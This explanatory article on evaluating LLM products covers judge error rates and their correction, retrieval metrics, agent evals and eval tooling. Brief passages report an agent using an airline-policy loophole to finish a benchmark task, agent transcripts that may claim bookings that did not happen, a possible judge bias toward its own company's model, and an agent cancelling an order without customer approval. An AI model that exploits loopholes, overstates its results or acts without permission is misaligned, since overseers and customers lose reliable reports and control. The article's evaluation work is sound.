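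Vaugrante and Hagendorff's results give a good reason to report the two rates separately. Their ten models also checked 600 answers to difficult exam questions against the correct answers. The models averaged 96.5% accuracy, and every judge design scored between 92.7% and 98.3%, but the kind of error varied a lot. Wrong answers that the judge accepted made up 81% of the errors with a short prompt and 52% with a long, detailed one. A team that tracked only accuracy could change a prompt and not notice that the judge had become much stricter. The accuracy figures are probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used the judges' verdict as the correct label whenever at least 90% of the designs agreed.

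### Correcting the failure rate

Even a good judge gives a misleading failure rate, because it misses some failures and raises some false alarms. If the team knows the TPR and TNR, it can correct for both:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1)

Take a judge with a TPR of 80% and a TNR of 95% that flags 14% of outputs. The corrected rate is (0.14 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1), or 0.09/0.75, which is 12%. The counts for 1,000 outputs show why:

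| | Judge flags | Judge passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real failures | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Good outputs | 44 | 836 | 880 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The course has its own library for this, *judgy*, which estimates the pass rate. In its formula "positive" means a pass, whereas in the current FAQ it means a fail, so anyone who copies rates from one to the other has to swap them. In this example, forgetting to swap them would give a pass rate of 108%.

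The corrected figure is still uncertain because the TPR and TNR come from small samples. With 40 failures in the test set, a TPR of 80% is uncertain by about 12 points either way. This has a modest effect on the result, since a TPR from 68% to 92% would put the failure rate between 14% and 10%. The TNR has a larger effect because most outputs are good. If it were 90% instead of 95%, the corrected failure rate would be about 6%, half the original estimate.

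Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. In one of their examples, the judge catches 70% of wrong answers and accepts 90% of right ones. Getting an interval less than 10 points wide in that case takes about 200 human labels, however many outputs the judge grades. They suggest first labelling about ten right and ten wrong answers, then focusing the remaining labelling where the judge's errors add most to the uncertainty.

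Their approach gives a failure rate of 12%, plus or minus roughly 9 points, for the 1,000 outputs above, with 40 failures and 40 good outputs in the test set. If the expert labelled 80 random outputs instead, the uncertainty would be about 7 points, so the judge doesn't help with a single estimate. It becomes worthwhile when it can flag individual failures for someone to fix, or when the team can reuse the same TPR and TNR for many later batches.

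Reusing them is risky if the product has changed. Suppose a new version fails 15% of the time, up from 12%, but its failures are harder to spot and the judge now catches only half of them. The judge will flag just under 12% of outputs. Correcting this figure with the old TPR gives a failure rate of 9%, so the team will think the product has improved.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports this kind of reversal in real data. One judge assessed two small models' answers to biology questions. Its TPR + TNR − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a coin flip, was 0.53 for one model's answers and 0.18 for the other's. In one comparison on this subject, applying the judge's error rates for one model to both models led to a confident conclusion that the worse model was better. The correction divides by TPR + TNR − 1, so when the judge is weak, it magnifies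 any mismatch in error rates.

An alternative called PPI++ performed better in Fiedler's simulations. It starts with the failure rate in a human-labelled sample from the version under test, then adjusts that rate according to how the judge's verdicts on the sample differ from its verdicts on all the outputs. If the judge is poor, the adjustment gets little weight. But the team needs new human labels for every version it compares, so the judge saves much less labelling than expected. Even a team that prefers the simpler correction should label some outputs from each new version to check whether the judge's error rates have changed.

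### Ready-made scores

Many evaluation libraries offer judges for general qualities such as "helpfulness" or "coherence", which a team can run without labelling anything. In July 2025, Husain and Shankar quoted a teaching assistant's view that such scores waste time at best and at worst create unjustified confidence. They have since removed the quotation, but they still advise against using generic scores to measure quality, though a team may use them to find interesting traces. They take the same view of ROUGE and BERTScore, which measure how closely an output resembles a reference text, although they accept similarity measures for search systems. Their example is an estate agent's assistant that suggests viewings at unavailable times. Such a message could easily get a high helpfulness score, but a few lines of code would catch the error.

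General qualities are often the easiest to measure. Instacart's judge did best on professionalism, and the models' sentiment ratings in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study were within 0.4 points of people's on average. The better objection to scoring these qualities is that the scores may have little to do with what makes the product fail. Husain says generic scores have tended not to correlate with his experts' verdicts, though he gives no figures. A team with 100 labelled traces can check this in an afternoon by running the ready-made score on all of them and seeing whether the failures score lower.

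### Models that judge their own outputs

In July 2025, Husain and Shankar said that using the same model to run a product and to judge it was usually fine for narrow pass/fail questions, since judging is a different task, but they advised against it for open-ended preferences or overall quality. *AI Evals* no longer includes that exception. It acknowledges research showing that models can be biased when they evaluate their own outputs, but says that agreement with human labels is what counts. It recommends trying another model if a team can't get good agreement.

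Vaugrante and Hagendorff provide some recent but weak evidence of such favouritism. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the exam answers that their judges checked, and one judge, Gemini 3.7 Flash, came from the same company. In every set-up, at least 96.6% of that judge's errors were wrong answers that it accepted. On answers where nearly all the judges agreed, three OpenAI models erred only by rejecting correct answers. The researchers suggest that this may be a form of self-preference. But all the answers came from one model, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient with any model's answers. To tell the difference, someone would have to test it on answers from another company's model as well.

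The FAQ's advice is sound for a team with one product and one model. If the judge is too lenient on its own model's outputs, it will miss failures in the test set, and the TPR will be low. But if the team uses that judge to choose between its current model and a competitor's, a TPR measured on the current model's outputs may not apply to the competitor's. Fiedler describes this problem. The team therefore needs human labels for outputs from both models.

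## Retrieval, multi-step systems and evaluation tools

Many products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the product searches a collection of documents and a model answers from the results. When an answer is wrong, the search may have missed the right document or the model may have misread it, and the two faults need different fixes. The "LLM Evals FAQ" therefore recommends testing the search first, then the answers.

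Suppose the search finds the needed document for 80% of questions, and the model answers 90% of those correctly. If the model can't answer without the document, 72% of all answers will be right. A perfect model would raise this only to 80%, while a perfect search would raise it to 90%. A team that checked only the final answers would not know whether to improve the search or the model.

### Search and answers

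Husain and Shankar borrow their retrieval measures from search engineering. Recall@k is the share of all relevant documents that appear in the top k results, and Precision@k is the share of the top k results that are relevant. The reciprocal rank is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant result, and the mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is its average over many questions. Suppose four documents are relevant to a question. The search returns five documents, three of them relevant, and the first relevant one is in second place. Recall@5 is 3/4 (0.75), Precision@5 is 3/5 (0.6), and the reciprocal rank is 1/2 (0.5).

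The right measure depends on the product. If the model reads all five results, recall probably matters most, because the model can ignore irrelevant documents as long as the relevant ones are included. Returning more documents can't lower recall, but the extra text may distract the model. Rank matters more when the product passes on only the top one or two results.

Measuring recall takes a lot of work because someone has to identify every relevant document in the collection. Husain and Shankar avoid this by starting with a document, extracting a key fact, and having a model write a question that the fact would answer. The search should then return that document. Each question has only one known relevant document, so its Recall@5 is either 0 or 1 and its Precision@5 can't be higher than 0.2, which makes precision not much use on a test set like this.

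These questions may also make the search look better than it is, although Husain and Shankar give no figures on this. From a lease containing "a refundable pet deposit of $300 applies", a model might generate "How much is the refundable pet deposit?" A tenant is more likely to write "can i bring my dog". The model's question will usually be easier to match because it shares several words with the lease, while the tenant's shares none. The test can also make the search look worse than it is. If the search returns a different document with the same deposit information, the test counts a miss even though the tenant would get the right answer. A team can find out which effect is larger by having an expert mark the relevant documents for 50 real questions, then comparing recall on those with recall on the generated questions.

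Questions written this way always have an answer in the collection, so they can't test whether the product declines to answer when it should. To test this, Husain and Shankar suggest a set with roughly equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, including some with false premises. The product has to answer the answerable ones and decline the rest. A product that refused everything would pass about half of this set, so the team should report separate pass rates for the two kinds of question.

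For the answers themselves, *AI Evals* points to a scheme by Jason Liu, a consultant on RAG systems, called "There Are Only 6 RAG Evals". Liu considers the question (Q), the retrieved context (C) and the answer (A), and asks how well each fits another. Three items make six such ordered pairs, and Husain and Shankar pick out three of them:

| Relation | What it checks | How the pet-deposit question could fail |
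|---|---|---|
| C given Q | Whether the context is relevant to the question | The search returns the parking policy |
| A given C | Whether the answer is faithful to the context | The lease says $300 and the answer says $250 |
| A given Q | Whether the answer addresses the question | The answer explains which breeds the building allows |

An answer can pass one of these checks and still be wrong. For example, if the search returns last year's lease, the model can faithfully report last year's deposit. Error analysis may also reveal faults outside the scheme, such as a medical assistant confusing adult and child doses. Husain and Shankar warn against using ready-made prompts for these checks, for the same reason they want teams to validate any judge against human labels.

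In 2025, a widely read article declared that retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) was dead. Husain and Shankar reply that the article argued only against having coding agents find passages by their similarity to the query. Claude Code still retrieves information, but the agent runs its own searches and decides what to open next, so there is no single list of results to score. A team could still calculate recall over all the files the agent opened, and count the searches separately as a measure of cost.

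### Conversations and agents

An agent may take dozens of steps, and checking each one would be slow, so Husain and Shankar recommend first judging, pass or fail, whether the whole conversation met the user's goal. The reviewer reads what the user saw, and looks at tool calls and intermediate steps only if something went wrong. If the agent hands the user to a person, the trace should continue until the user's need is resolved, because many failures come from handing over too early, too late or without enough context.

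The agent's closing message is poor evidence of success. Anthropic separates the transcript, in which an agent might write that it has booked a flight, from the outcome, which is whether the reservation exists in the database. Checking the outcome also has problems if the test's author did not foresee every good result. Claude Opus 4.5 failed a flight-booking task in a public benchmark because it found a loophole in the airline's policy, and Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer than the expected one. The airline might disagree, and a benchmark can't settle whether an agent should use loopholes, so a product team has to decide that for its own agent.

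One successful run is also weak evidence that an agent is reliable, since it may do different things on the same task. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds 75% of the time, which has a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row (0.75³). For a support agent, the 42% figure is often closer to what customers care about, because they expect the agent to work every time.

When a conversation fails, Husain and Shankar try to reproduce the failure as simply as possible. In their example, a shopping bot states the wrong return policy on the fourth turn. The developer asks a fresh copy of the bot, "What is the return window for product X1000?" If the copy also answers wrongly, the earlier turns did not cause the error, and the developer can look for a simpler fault in the search or the bot's information. If the copy answers correctly, the earlier turns may have caused the error,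 or it may have happened by chance. A bot that is wrong half the time will pass a single retry half the time, so it is worth asking five or ten times.

Some failures depend on the conversation. A team can test for these by replaying the first N − 1 turns of a real conversation and checking what the product does next, or by having another model play the user for the whole conversation. Husain and Shankar often get better results from the replay because the user's messages are real, though they find it less flexible. The replay also keeps the old version's replies, so it can't show how the conversation might have changed if a new version had asked a clarifying question on the second turn. A simulated user can respond to that change but may not behave much like a customer. Anthropic says evals for conversational agents often need a simulated user.

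For tool calls, Husain and Shankar recommend checking the tool's name, its arguments, the result and the state of the system afterwards separately. For the order-cancellation agent, the team checks that the agent chose the cancellation tool, that it gave the right order number, that the tool reported success and that the order's status changed. Separate checks make the fault easier to find. If the agent chose the right tool but gave the wrong order number, it misread the request. If the tool reports success but the order's status stays the same, the fault is probably in the shop's software. A call can pass all four checks even though the customer never approved the cancellation, so the team also has to test for permission.

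Coding agents are easier to check, because tests can run the code. For an agent with a wide range of tasks, *AI Evals* suggests starting with public benchmarks and adding a private set of difficult tasks from the organisation's own work. It also describes how the team behind GitHub Copilot tested code completion. They deleted function bodies from existing projects, had the model rewrite them and ran the projects' own tests. They also tracked whether users kept the suggested code, which the tests can't measure.

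### Finding the step that fails

When an agent's work has distinct stages, a team can count the agent's failures in a transition failure matrix. Each row is the last stage that succeeded, and each column is the stage where the first failure occurred. In the FAQ's example, 12 failures occur between GenSQL, where the agent writes a database query, and ExecSQL, where the system runs it. Two occur between DecideTool, where the agent chooses a tool, and PlanCal, where it plans a calendar action. Husain and Shankar would investigate the 12 SQL failures first.

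This is reasonable if the team wants to remove as many failures as possible, but the counts don't show which step is least reliable. To find that, the team has to divide each count by the number of traces that reached the step. Suppose 400 traces went from GenSQL to ExecSQL and 20 went from DecideTool to PlanCal. The failure rates would be 3% and 10%, so the calendar step would look less reliable, and it would cause more failures if customers used it more. But 2 failures in 20 traces is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so the team should read more calendar traces before drawing a conclusion.

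The matrix also shows where a failure appeared, which may not be where it began. A badly written query often causes no trouble until the system tries to run it, so the 12 failures could come mostly from GenSQL, the stage that the matrix counts as successful.

Because the matrix counts only first failures, it makes later stages look more reliable than they are. *TRAIL*, a benchmark by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025), gives an idea of how many errors this can leave out. Four people with experience in debugging software annotated 148 traces of agents that searched the web or fixed bugs, and marked 841 errors, an average of 5.68 per trace. Recording only the first error in each trace would have captured at most 148 of them, or 18%. Most products would probably miss a smaller share, because the benchmark's tasks were difficult and the researchers gave the bug-fixing agent extra constraints,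 such as limits on output length, to provoke mistakes. Some of the later errors may also have followed from the first. Still, a team that uses the matrix should rebuild it after each major fix.

### Buying or building tools

Husain is often asked for his favourite eval vendor, and he answers in *AI Evals* that he has none. He comes across LangSmith, Arize and Braintrust most often in his work and considers their core features very similar. When he helps clients choose, he cares more about the quality of a vendor's support than about features, which change too quickly for a comparison to stay accurate. He had already said this in *Seriously Hamel. Stop the bullshit. What’s your favorite eval vendor?* (2025).

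Husain compared the three vendors' products once, for *Selecting The Right AI Evals Tool*, in October 2025. A representative for each completed the same course assignment while he, Shankar and Bryan Bischof, who led the development of AI features at the analytics company Hex, commented. The panel liked how easily LangSmith's users could go from reading a trace to experimenting with it, but found its screens cluttered. They thought Braintrust had the clearest interface. They found that Arize's open-source tool, Phoenix, suited people who work in notebooks, documents that combine code with its results, but that its output was hard to read. They worried most about a Braintrust feature in which an AI agent wrote a rubric and immediately scored the outputs against it, because a high score could hide a bad rubric. These are three experts' impressions of demonstrations from mid-2025, so they are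 more useful as a list of things to look for than as a ranking.

Husain and Shankar advise teams to build their own interface for reviewing traces, and call this the most valuable investment in the whole process. In his talk *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain (2026) lists making annotators read raw JSON, a data format meant for programs, as a common mistake. A custom tool can show an email as an email, collapse tool outputs until they're needed, and let the reviewer record a verdict with one key. It can also show the confirmation or the changed database record beside the conversation, so an expert who can't read code can see whether the assistant made the appointment. A coding agent can build such a tool in hours.

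Husain writes that teams with custom tools iterate "~10x faster". This is an impression, and he doesn't say which teams he compared or what he timed. Teams that build their own tools may also have already taken reviewing seriously. Even a smaller gain would easily justify building a tool. If a custom tool cut the time per trace from two minutes to one, a team that reviewed 100 traces every two weeks would save about 43 hours a year.

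Most vendor tools record complete traces, track metrics, queue examples for annotation and provide a place to try out prompts, and a team would be unwise to rebuild these features. Husain uses the tools mainly to store data and builds his own screens on top, so he cares whether he can export everything in bulk and write annotations back. He thinks buying an annotation tool may be justified when a company has to coordinate dozens of annotators in different places and control what each can see. The choice between building and buying annotation tools is also less stark than it was in 2025. At the 2026 AI Engineer Europe conference, a speaker showed annotation views in Braintrust that users can generate and customize themselves.

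The vendors have also adopted some of the FAQ's method. Langfuse's *Error analysis* teaches customers to read traces first and then derive categories from their notes, in nearly the same terms as Husain and Shankar. Other products are meant to automate much of this reading. LangChain's *Improve agent quality with Insights Agent and Multi-turn Evals, now in LangSmith* announces a feature that sorts conversations by how people use an agent and another that scores whole conversations. MLflow's *Tired of Reviewing Traces?* introduces automatic issue detection on the grounds that reading traces one by one "doesn't scale". According to VentureBeat's *LangSmith Engine closes the agent debugging loop automatically*, a newer LangChain product detects failures, finds their causes in the code and drafts fixes in a single pass.

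### Automating the reading

Husain and Shankar let a model propose groups for an expert's notes, match new notes to existing failure modes, look for patterns in the labels and suggest changes to prompts. They don't let it do the first reading, approve the final categories or supply the labels for testing a judge.

In September 2026, Husain and Isaac Flath, a fellow developer, held a livestream to test how far automation had come. They tried commands that Anthropic had added to a Claude Code plugin to build evals, check the graders and use the evals to improve an application. They ran the commands on conversations from an apartment-leasing assistant.

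They found three faults. First, the plugin listed several possible failures and had them choose one to turn into an eval before they had read any conversations. They took the recommended option, the rules for transferring calls, without knowing whether the assistant broke those rules. Second, the plugin had them check its labels by reading long conversations in a text file and typing corrections into a chat, until they asked it to build a web page for this. Later it showed them only the totals and prompted them to say whether they would have scored any case differently. Third, the finished evaluator combined four checks into one verdict, although ordinary code could have handled three of them, such as whether the assistant spoke during the transfer.

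But the plugin was better at finding problems than any other automatic approach Husain had seen. It found faults in handoffs to humans, formatting and voice call handling, including some that other tools had missed. He decided not to use it for now, and its developer told him he would update it in response. Husain says Anthropic also stressed looking at data and sampling it intelligently when it announced the plugin, so the disagreement seems to be about how the plugin leads people through the work. This was one trial on one product, and Husain does not count the faults the plugin found or missed. He also prefers a free set of tools he wrote with Shankar.

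Husain and Shankar (2026), in *Evals Skills for Coding Agents*, describe those tools, eight sets of instructions, or "skills", for a coding agent. One inspects an existing eval set-up for common mistakes. Another builds a review page, picks a varied sample of traces and organises the reviewer's notes into failure modes. The rest cover jobs such as writing a judge's prompt and testing the judge against human labels. The agent does the preparation, but the reviewer still does the first reading of the traces, as the FAQ advises. Husain and Shankar have not published a test of whether teams find more faults with the skills than without them.

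Few studies measure how well automatic reading works. One, which *AI Evals* lists as "Do Automated Evals Work?" and Husain's consultancy, Parlance Labs, hosts, compares automated results with people's labels on 100 traces. That is enough to show whether a tool misses common faults, but too few to show how well it catches a rare one. If a fault occurs in 5 of the 100 traces and the tool finds 4, its true catch rate could be anywhere from about 28% to over 99%.

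*TRAIL* is a larger test. Models had to find the errors that people had marked in the 148 traces and give each error's type and the step where it occurred. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11% on the two combined. The test is demanding, since a model that finds the right step but chooses the wrong type gets no credit, and some traces were too long for the models to take in at once. The result also dates from 2025, and models have improved so much since then that it is weak evidence of what they can do now. The same is true of Shankar's classroom demonstrations from that year, which she describes in *How to Master AI Evals*. She would paste a trace into ChatGPT and ask whether the assistant was correct, and it would say yes and miss the errors.

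Even a much higher score on *TRAIL* would not fully answer Husain and Shankar's objection, because its researchers defined the types of error in advance, such as choosing the wrong tool or ignoring an instruction about length. In *The Revenge of the Data Scientist*, Husain argues that because of criteria drift, no model can look at the data on people's behalf. This is convincing for matters of policy or taste, such as how soon a confused tenant should reach a human, but less so for the many faults that any careful reader would recognise. Husain himself often finds such faults in fields he doesn't know, for instance when a chatbot gets confused because people split one thought across several text messages, and a good model should be able to find them too.

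A team can check this on its own product. The expert reads 100 traces and lists the failure modes, the tool does the same without seeing the list, and the expert then decides which of the tool's findings are real. Suppose the expert finds 12 failure modes and the tool finds 10 real ones, 8 of which are on the expert's list. The tool has found two-thirds of that list. If it has also found two-thirds of all the failure modes, there are about 15 in total, and the expert and the tool have found 14 of them. The real total is probably higher, because both tend to notice the obvious faults. But the team would still learn which 4 failure modes it would miss by leaving the reading to the tool, and which 2 the expert overlooked.
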